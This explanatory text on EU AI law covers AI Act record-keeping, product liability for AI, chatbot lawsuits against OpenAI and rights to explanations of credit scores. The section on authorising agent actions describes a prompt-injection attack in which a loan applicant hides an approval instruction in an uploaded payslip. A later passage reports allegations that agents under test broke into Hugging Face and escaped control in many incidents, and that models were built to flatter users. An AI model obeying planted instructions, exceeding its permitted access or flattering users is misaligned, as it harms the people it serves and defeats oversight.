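Months after a refusal, nobody can explain it reliably from memory. The AI Act therefore requires several kinds of record for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. The Omnibus changed some of the details:

| Record | Main duty | Change made by the Omnibus |
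|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The provider writes it before the sale and keeps it up to date | Firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized may also use the simplified form |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | The system must be able to record events throughout its lifetime | None |
| Storage of logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | None |
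| EU database (Articles 49 and 71) | The provider registers itself and its system before the sale | Shorter entries for providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk class |
| Monitoring after the sale (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance | Guidance replaces a binding template for the monitoring plan |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | The provider reports them to the authorities | None |

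The technical documentation must show that the system meets the requirements, and the provider has to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The logs must help people detect risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after the sale and check how it operates in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, has to work out which events to log.

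Most of the EU database is open to the public, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and critical infrastructure appears only in national registers. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, and they may not use one its provider hasn't registered. Private companies don't have to register their use, so the database would include the system from Milan but not the bank in Antwerp.

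Under Article 72, the firm must gather data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so it can't just wait for complaints. Providers still need a monitoring plan, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, the European Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for it. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for credit scoring apply.

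Article 27 also requires the bank to write its own document, a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, before it first uses the system. The assessment describes how and how often the bank will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Most private companies are exempt, but lenders that use AI to score people's credit are not. The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

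The European Union postponed some of these duties (Articles 11, 12, 19, 26 and 27) to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It did not postpone Articles 49, 71, 72 and 73, which have formally applied since August 2026. This has little practical effect, because systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt. If the firm in Milan had started selling its system in 2027, the electrician's refusal might have left none of these records.

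### Tracing the refusal

In October 2028, seven months after the refusal, the electrician learns that the bank still had her old loan down as unpaid. She complains, and the financial supervisor opens an inquiry. Several records could help it, but each has limits:

| Question | Where to look | Where the trail may break |
|---|---|---|
| How did the system reach 570 points? | Logs | The firm may have deleted its copy after six months |
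| Which version of the model read the statement? | Logs and the supplier's release notes | The supplier may have updated the model without renaming it |
| Had anyone tested for this mistake? | Technical documentation | The tests cover the January version |
| Why was the pass mark 600? | The bank's credit policy | The AI Act does not expressly require the bank to record its reasons |
| What did the clerk check? | The bank's file on the application | The file may show her click but not what she read |
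| Did the same thing happen to others? | The firm's monitoring data | The bank may not know which refusals were wrong |

The six-month minimum is short for a dispute about a loan. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so the supervisor could argue that credit scoring needs longer. The bank must also keep its logs with its other records under financial services law, which may set a longer period. The firm in Milan is not a financial institution, so that rule does not apply to it. The supervisor might find the score at the bank but no record of how the model read the statement. Keeping everything for ten years would solve this, but the software firm would then hold thousands of people's bank statements long after it needed them.

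Missing version numbers can be just as damaging. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers and deployers keep changing language-model applications after release, so a regulator may inspect a different system from the one that ran a week earlier. If the supplier has withdrawn the February version, nobody can run the electrician's statement through it again. The firm could have required the supplier to give notice of updates and keep old versions available, but only if it thought of this when negotiating the contract.

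Wrong refusals are also hard to find in the monitoring data because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. The hospital has the same problem with the nurses it rejected. To find these errors, the bank or the firm would have to review the statements in a sample of refused applications by hand. A monitoring plan without this step would miss the errors that harm applicants most.

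The inquiry may also involve several forums. The bank answers to the financial supervisor, the firm in Milan may answer to a different market surveillance authority, and the model's supplier answers to the AI Office. A data protection authority and a court might also become involved. Bovens calls this the *problem of many eyes*, in which an actor faces several forums that judge it by different criteria. The electrician also faces the risk that each authority sees only part of the chain. The Omnibus helps a little by requiring the market surveillance authority to give national bodies that enforce equality law access to the documents they need for their work and, where necessary, to get those documents from the provider or deployer.

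There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects. For example, researchers often called for human oversight without specifying who should review the output, what evidence they should use and what authority they should have to overrule it.

### When an error becomes a serious incident

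An ordinary mistake can stay between the bank, the firm and the electrician. A *serious incident* must go to the authorities. The Act defines it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
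- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood of this. After a death, suspicion is enough. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
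| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

If the facts are still unclear, the provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A bank that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the bank must take on the reporting duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to report incidents.

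Refusing the electrician a loan is probably not a serious incident on its own, because a lost loan is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. But suppose the updated model mainly misreads statements from foreign banks, so the system wrongly refuses immigrants more often than other applicants. This could be unlawful discrimination, which would breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. If so, the firm would have to report it within 15 days.

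Those 15 days start only when somebody notices the incident. A death is hard to overlook, but discrimination may become visible only when someone compares hundreds of refusals. The deadline therefore gives a company some reason not to look. Article 72 is meant to counter this by requiring active monitoring, but an authority would have to prove that the monitoring was inadequate, which is harder than proving that a report was late.

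Once the firm has reported the incident, it must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before it informs the authorities, it may not change the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence and gives the firm a reason to report quickly, since each day of delay may mean more wrong refusals. Article 73 does not restrict the supplier in the same way, so the supplier could replace the faulty model before anyone had examined it.

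### Who authorised the action?

The system in Milan only reads documents and calculates a score. An AI agent could also look up the electrician in a debt register, pass her documents to a second agent and send her the refusal. If it searched the register by name, it might get the debts of another woman with the same name. The register's log would show a valid request from the bank, but not who had decided that a name was enough to identify her.

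*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a review of 89 sources. It distinguishes five layers in an agent's work: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent that plans the task, any sub-agents, and the tools or databases they use. A valid password or access token establishes which agent made a request, but not that anyone with the necessary authority had allowed that request for that task.

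They propose checking authorisation every time an agent uses a tool, instead of giving it broad access at the start. The record of each request would include every party in the chain of delegation, the action and its target, the limits of the permission, the time or session, and evidence of where the relevant information came from. In the electrician's case, the chain might run from the clerk through the bank and its main agent to the sub-agent that searched the register. The record would also show whether the bank had permitted searches by name alone.

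Surapani and colleagues keep the origin of the information separate from the chain of delegation, because an agent can have permission to act and still act on bad information. Here, the record would show that the debts came from the register and that the agent searched for a name without a date of birth. It could also expose an attack in which an applicant hides an instruction to approve the loan in an uploaded payslip, and the agent obeys it using the bank's authority. Every permission would look valid, so only the origin of the instruction would show that it came from the applicant.

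Article 12 requires logs but does not expressly require either kind of trail for a credit-scoring agent. A provider could argue that a list of timestamps and scores is enough, although an agent that takes many steps would be hard to monitor from such a list. Under the review's stricter standard, every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within the limits of what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions.

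## Liability when an AI system causes harm

An injured person may be as interested as an inspector in the record of an AI agent's permissions, because she needs evidence to win compensation in court. How much evidence she needs depends on the kind of claim she brings.

Suppose a company in Utrecht starts selling an app in January 2027 that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. In February it releases an update. A week later, before lunch, a teacher in Leipzig takes the 14 units the app recommends. Her blood sugar drops too low, and she faints and breaks her hip.

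Under *fault liability*, she can claim compensation if the company was careless, for example because it barely tested the update. *Strict liability* for defective products does not depend on carelessness. If a defect in the app injured her, the company generally has to pay even if its engineers were as careful as anyone could ask. She must prove three things:

| | Fault liability | Strict product liability |
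|---|---|---|
| Damage | She suffered a loss that the law compensates | The same, but the law usually covers fewer kinds of loss |
| What went wrong | The company took less care than it owed her | The app was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Causation | The carelessness caused the damage | The defect caused the damage |

Suppose a patient faints after taking an insulin dose set by an AI system. Her hospital records prove the damage, but she must also prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Both are harder to prove, even under strict liability, because a correct dose can also make someone faint if she then skips lunch.

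Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada depended on proving that the airline was at fault. His evidence was unusually good because he had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him, and another page of the airline's website gave the correct rule. The tribunal ruled on the merits that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts.

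### Why opaque systems make proof difficult

The teacher's screen shows what the app recommended but not why. To prove fault, she has to show what a careful company would have done differently, but the test records are in Utrecht. One wrong dose may not be enough to prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a program that never makes mistakes. She might have to find out how often the app makes such mistakes and how often its competitors do.

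Causation can be even harder to prove. Suppose a company carelessly releases an update that produces 300 dangerous recommendations per million, and proper testing would have prevented 100 of them. If a patient can't show whether hers was one of those 100, the probability that carelessness caused her injury is one in three. English and American courts normally ask whether the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, so she and the other 299 patients would all lose. German judges normally have to be convinced of the cause, which is a stricter standard.

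If the risk is *r*₀ with proper care and *r*₁ without it, the probability that carelessness caused a given injury is (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*₁, which exceeds one half only if *r*₁ is more than twice *r*₀. If liability were decided on statistics alone, a company could raise a risk by 90 per cent and pay nobody, while a company that raised it by 110 per cent might have to pay every victim, including people who would have been injured even with proper care.

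Better evidence can overcome this problem. If the company kept the January version and the logs of the teacher's readings, an expert could run the same readings through both versions. If the January version gave 8 units and the February version gave 14, that would be strong evidence that the update was at fault. But the teacher needs a way to make the company hand over the January version and the logs.

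### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives her one. It replaces a directive from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product at all. The new rules cover products that enter the market or service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved by a day.)

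Software, including AI, now counts as a product unless it is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. If another company's model inside the insulin app caused the error, the teacher could sue both the app's maker and the model's maker.

The law firm Covington (2025) lists medically recognised psychological harm, property damage of any amount and the loss or corruption of data among the losses a claimant can recover. The Directive does not cover business property or data used only for work.

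Claimants still have to prove damage, defect and causation, but the Directive helps them in four ways:

1. *Disclosure.* If the teacher presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's guide, the company may also have to organise the evidence so that others can understand it.
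2. *Presumed defect.* The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
3. *Presumed causation.* Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of such a defect.
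4. *Excessive difficulty.* If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant must first show that whichever she wants the court to presume is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. Recommending 14 units before a small salad might count as an obvious malfunction, and fainting from low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin. If the app recommended 9 units where a doctor would have chosen 8, the teacher would probably need the fourth rule. She would then have to show that a defect was likely, even though she couldn't explain how the app works.

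The second rule links compensation to the AI Act. Once a high-risk requirement applies, a claimant can probably prove a defect more easily by showing that the requirement was breached. The Omnibus postponed those requirements, to August 2028 for AI in medical devices, so this easier way to prove a defect is delayed too. Existing safety law for medical devices may still provide one.

#### Harm after an update

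Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This defence suits products that stay the same after sale, such as kettles, better than an app that changes every month. The new Directive makes the manufacturer responsible for as long as the product remains under its control, including for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. So the company in Utrecht can't defend itself by showing that the January version was safe.

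It could still invoke the *development risk defence*, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If an app remains under the company's control, knowledge gained after the first sale also counts. Covington reports that Germany and eight other countries chose to keep the defence, some with exceptions, while Finland's draft omits it. A Finnish patient could therefore get compensation for a failure that nobody could have foreseen, which partly answers Matthias's worry about a responsibility gap.

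#### What it leaves out

Under the Directive's recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. So the electrician who lost her loan, the nurse whom the program wrongly rejected and a passenger like Moffatt could not claim compensation under the Directive.

Advice from a chatbot is a harder case, because the Directive treats software, but not information, as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could compare its output to that column. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produces the dangerous answers, which makes the chatbot more like the insulin app than a newspaper. No court has yet had the chance to decide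 this under the new Directive.

### Which countries have transposed it

A directive binds member states, so a claimant generally can't rely on it against a company until her country has written it into national law. Reed Smith found that three countries, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia, had done so by late summer 2026. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

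Germany followed in October, when the Bundestag adopted its law (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law starts to cover apps and AI on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will probably be late, since a parliamentary notice gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed starting date (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). The Austrian government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

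In a country that misses the deadline for implementing the Directive, courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. If that fails, an injured person may be able to sue the state for the compensation she lost through its delay, but she would need a second lawsuit to do so.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's output. The proposal did not limit claims to the kinds of damage in the Product Liability Directive, so it might have helped the nurse. She would still have had to prove the breach and show that the output led to her loss.

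The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

Members of the European Parliament argued about AI liability again in October 2026. Socialists and Greens asked for a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives victims no general right to damages, so it can't replace a liability law for someone who has already suffered a loss.

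### Lawsuits over chatbots and deaths

In the United States, families are asking courts to apply ordinary liability law to chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes an allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help prove both fault and defect, because it suggests the company could have used a safer design.

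The parents also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes similar claims by other families and users, who allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and made users' mental health worse.

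OpenAI disputes causation and responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of the company's terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Causation is especially contentious in these cases because a person acted between the chatbot's words and the death. The claimants have to persuade a court that this act was a foreseeable result of how the company designed its product.

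Courts have issued several rulings, none of which settles whether ChatGPT was defective or caused a death:

- In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 cases so that one court could handle them. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) calls them all wrongful death suits, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion in which only five of the eight cases it describes involve such claims.
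- In April, a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal (2026) explains that a state case focuses on the mother's death and the federal case on his, and the judge doubted that the first would resolve the second.
- The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes this as a temporary restraining order, which protects someone while the case continues.

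Lawyers filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family.

Megan Garcia's earlier case against another company, Character.AI, got a little further. She sued it and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and the settlement doesn't establish what the law requires of other companies.

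### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have brought their own cases. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General wants Altman to be held personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct.

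On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and of designing its models to flatter users and make them dependent.

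On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its testing of AI agents, following a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It also accuses OpenAI of disclosing only 27 of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

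OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The accusations in all ten state suits remain unproven.

These cases avoid part of the families' problem with causation, because a state suing for deception generally has to show that the company's statements were misleading, not that they led to a particular death. The state can also ask the court to order the company to change how it works, which matters more to the public than compensation for one family.

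The amount owed would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Counting 80 incidents would bring the total to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, while counting a million misled users would bring it to $5 billion.

### When rules before the harm add something

Lawsuits can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules on four points to examine when the threat of lawsuits is enough.

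If a company understands its product's risks better than an authority does, it is better to let the company choose its precautions and make it pay when they fail. This favours liability for much AI, since the developer has the test results and the authority would struggle to set a threshold for every use. But sometimes the company doesn't know the risks either. Hospitals used the sepsis model for years without recognising how much it missed, and California's complaint cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. Compulsory testing and monitoring would at least produce that knowledge.

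A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability may give it too little reason to prevent a large accident. Suppose a precaution costs €100,000 a year and cuts the annual probability of a €50 million accident from 2 to 1 per cent. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents €500,000 of expected harm a year. But a firm with assets of €2 million would save only €20,000 a year in expected compensation, so it has no financial reason to buy it.

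Insurance can restore the incentive to take precautions, because an insurer that expects to pay claims can insist on them. However, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points to insurers' exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, which can leave a provider with only its own capital to pay for harm. Even the largest AI company's assets might not cover a catastrophe.

Some victims may never sue. The teacher knows that she broke her hip and which app she used, but the rejected nurse may not know that a program ranked her, and her loss may be too small to interest a lawyer. If only one in 20 such victims sues and wins, the company pays for 5 per cent of the harm it causes. If *s* is the chance that a victim wins compensation, *H* is the harm and *A* is the company's assets, the company's expected cost per accident is *s* × min(*H*, *A*), which cannot exceed *s* × *A* however large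 the harm.

Courts and lawyers cost money mainly after something goes wrong, while safety rules impose costs on every product they cover, including harmless ones. This favours liability over safety rules for low-risk products, such as a program that suggests recipes. The cost advantage shrinks when each case needs experts to reconstruct how a model behaved, or when families with similar claims have to sue one by one.

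By these criteria, liability may be enough when an AI system's failures cause visible, moderate injuries and its maker can pay for them. Rules that apply before harm occurs add most where victims don't notice the harm, as in recruitment and credit, or where one accident could cost more than the company owns. The AI Act's high-risk list broadly fits the first of these two cases. A death gives a family both knowledge of the harm and a strong reason to sue, so the large number of suits against OpenAI does not show that liability also works for recruitment.

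Shavell argued that using both regulation and liability is often best, and that meeting a safety rule should not automatically protect a company from liability, because a general rule can't fit every company's risks. The Product Liability Directive follows the same principle. If the app in Utrecht passes its conformity assessment but still gives the teacher a dangerous dose because of a defect, the company can use compliance as a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

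## Rights of users and of people affected by AI decisions

People have some rights that, unlike a claim for damages, don't require a loss. Some of these rights entitle them to information, for example that a chatbot is a machine. Others let them contest a decision. Still others protect them from harmful design, whatever terms of service they have accepted.

Users and people affected by AI decisions need different protection. A 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night chose the product and can in principle stop using it. She needs to know what she is talking to. Because stopping may be hard, she also needs a design that does not exploit her attachment. The electrician in Antwerp never chose the system that scored her and can't opt out of it. She needs to learn that a program was involved, find out why it gave her a low score, and get someone to correct the refusal.

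### Being told

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, deals with disclosure. In Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, the main duties are these:

| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot talks to people | Provider | Design it so that they learn it is AI | This is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| A system generates sound, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing |
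| A system reads emotions or sorts people by their bodies | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to it | Some lawful police work |
| Someone publishes a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that it is artificial | Art and satire need only a discreet notice |
| Someone publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that it is artificial | A human reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

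A *deepfake* is an artificial image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If an advertising agency makes a deepfake video of a government minister, the video generator's provider must put a mark in the file, and the agency must tell viewers that the video is artificial. A pupil who makes the same video at home is not a deployer and does not have to tell viewers, but the provider must still mark the file. If the mark is stored in the file's metadata, a screenshot will not include it.

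This weakness helps explain why the EU's code of practice on labelling generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking, as Faegre Drinker (2026) reports. The code is voluntary. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* notes that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally accepted it as a way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that don't follow the code must show that their own methods are equally adequate. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* describes a set of EU icons that deployers may also use. Generators that were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

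Article 50 requires that people receive this information by their first interaction or exposure. It does not require a chatbot to repeat the information, so a user who has confided in one for six months may have seen only a single notice on the first day.

### Do labels change what people believe?

The European Commission hopes that labels will help people make informed decisions and adjust how much they trust AI, but experiments only partly support this.

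Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. The AI label lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones, so a label of this kind does not help readers tell good information from bad.

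Labelling a text as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani, Weiyan Shi and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by an average of almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. This is reasonable, since whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

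Participants' behavior in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), an experiment by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, is harder to defend. They watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, even if they had read and believed a warning beforehand. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this.

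All three experiments tested labels on content, which are supposed to change what people believe. The notice on a chatbot has a more modest purpose, since it is useful for a person to learn that she is talking to a machine even if she carries on as before. But the evidence suggests that a label repairs only some of the damage to a minister shown in a fake confession.

### When a score is the decision

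The strongest European right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and is older than the AI Act. With some exceptions, Article 22 prohibits decisions made by software alone if they have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

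Often, however, one company calculates a score and another decides what to do with it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

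If the Court had accepted this, OQ could have got an explanation from nobody. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court instead worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court found it broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
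2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling.
3. *It must affect the person significantly.* The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

A credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR forbids such decisions, whether or not the person objects, unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

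Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the third step depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score can therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another. Suppose two banks buy scores from the same agency and both set the pass mark at 600. The first refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below the mark. The second examines the bank statements of applicants below the mark and lends to 40 of every 100. The score is a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second, but the Court did not say whether it would be one at a bank that refuses 80 of every 100.

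Holding credit agencies responsible is better for borrowers, because only the agency can explain the score that led to a loan being refused. Agencies can object that this makes them answer for lenders' conduct, which they neither control nor see. This is a real difficulty, though an agency can set conditions in its contracts or ask lenders how they use the score.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm each refusal. European data protection authorities addressed this in their 2018 guidelines, under which human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The bank would struggle to rely on the clerk in Antwerp, who never opened the electrician's bank statement. A clerk who reads every file and still nearly always follows the score is harder to classify, and there will be many such clerks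 because people tend to follow automated advice.

The electrician's case differs from OQ's in that her bank runs the scoring software itself. The bank, rather than the firm in Milan, is therefore probably the *controller*, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. She would have to put her questions to the bank, which may need the firm's help to answer them.

### What counts as an explanation

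When Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU considered what that means in a case from Austria, where a mobile operator had refused a phone contract to a customer, CK, on the basis of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court, the assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month, while the information the agency later gave her showed very good credit standing.

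An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency had told CK too little. When she tried to enforce this ruling, Vienna's city council found that the agency had done enough. The next court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check the answers, she would also need a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

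In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, adds that it must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula is therefore not enough. The Court suggested that a company could instead show how different data would have changed the result.

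For the electrician, such an explanation could take three sentences: "Your score was 570. The bank's pass mark is 600. Without the one unpaid loan that the system counted, you would have scored 630." With that explanation, she would have noticed the mistake in March instead of October, and she would not have needed to see any code.

With this method, the company chooses which comparisons to present, and a model with hundreds of inputs allows hundreds of them. An explanation of one refusal also can't show a pattern of discrimination.

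Companies often refuse to explain a decision because they say the explanation would reveal trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must then submit the allegedly secret information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The company therefore can't decide for itself what stays secret, but the customer, who in this case wanted a €10 phone contract, has to go through another procedure.

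### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR leaves a gap where a human takes a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills it:

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with any software | Based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems, even if a human decides |
| Effect required | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
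| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
| What the person learns | The logic applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Can she contest the result? | Yes, where a contract or consent is the basis | Not under this article |

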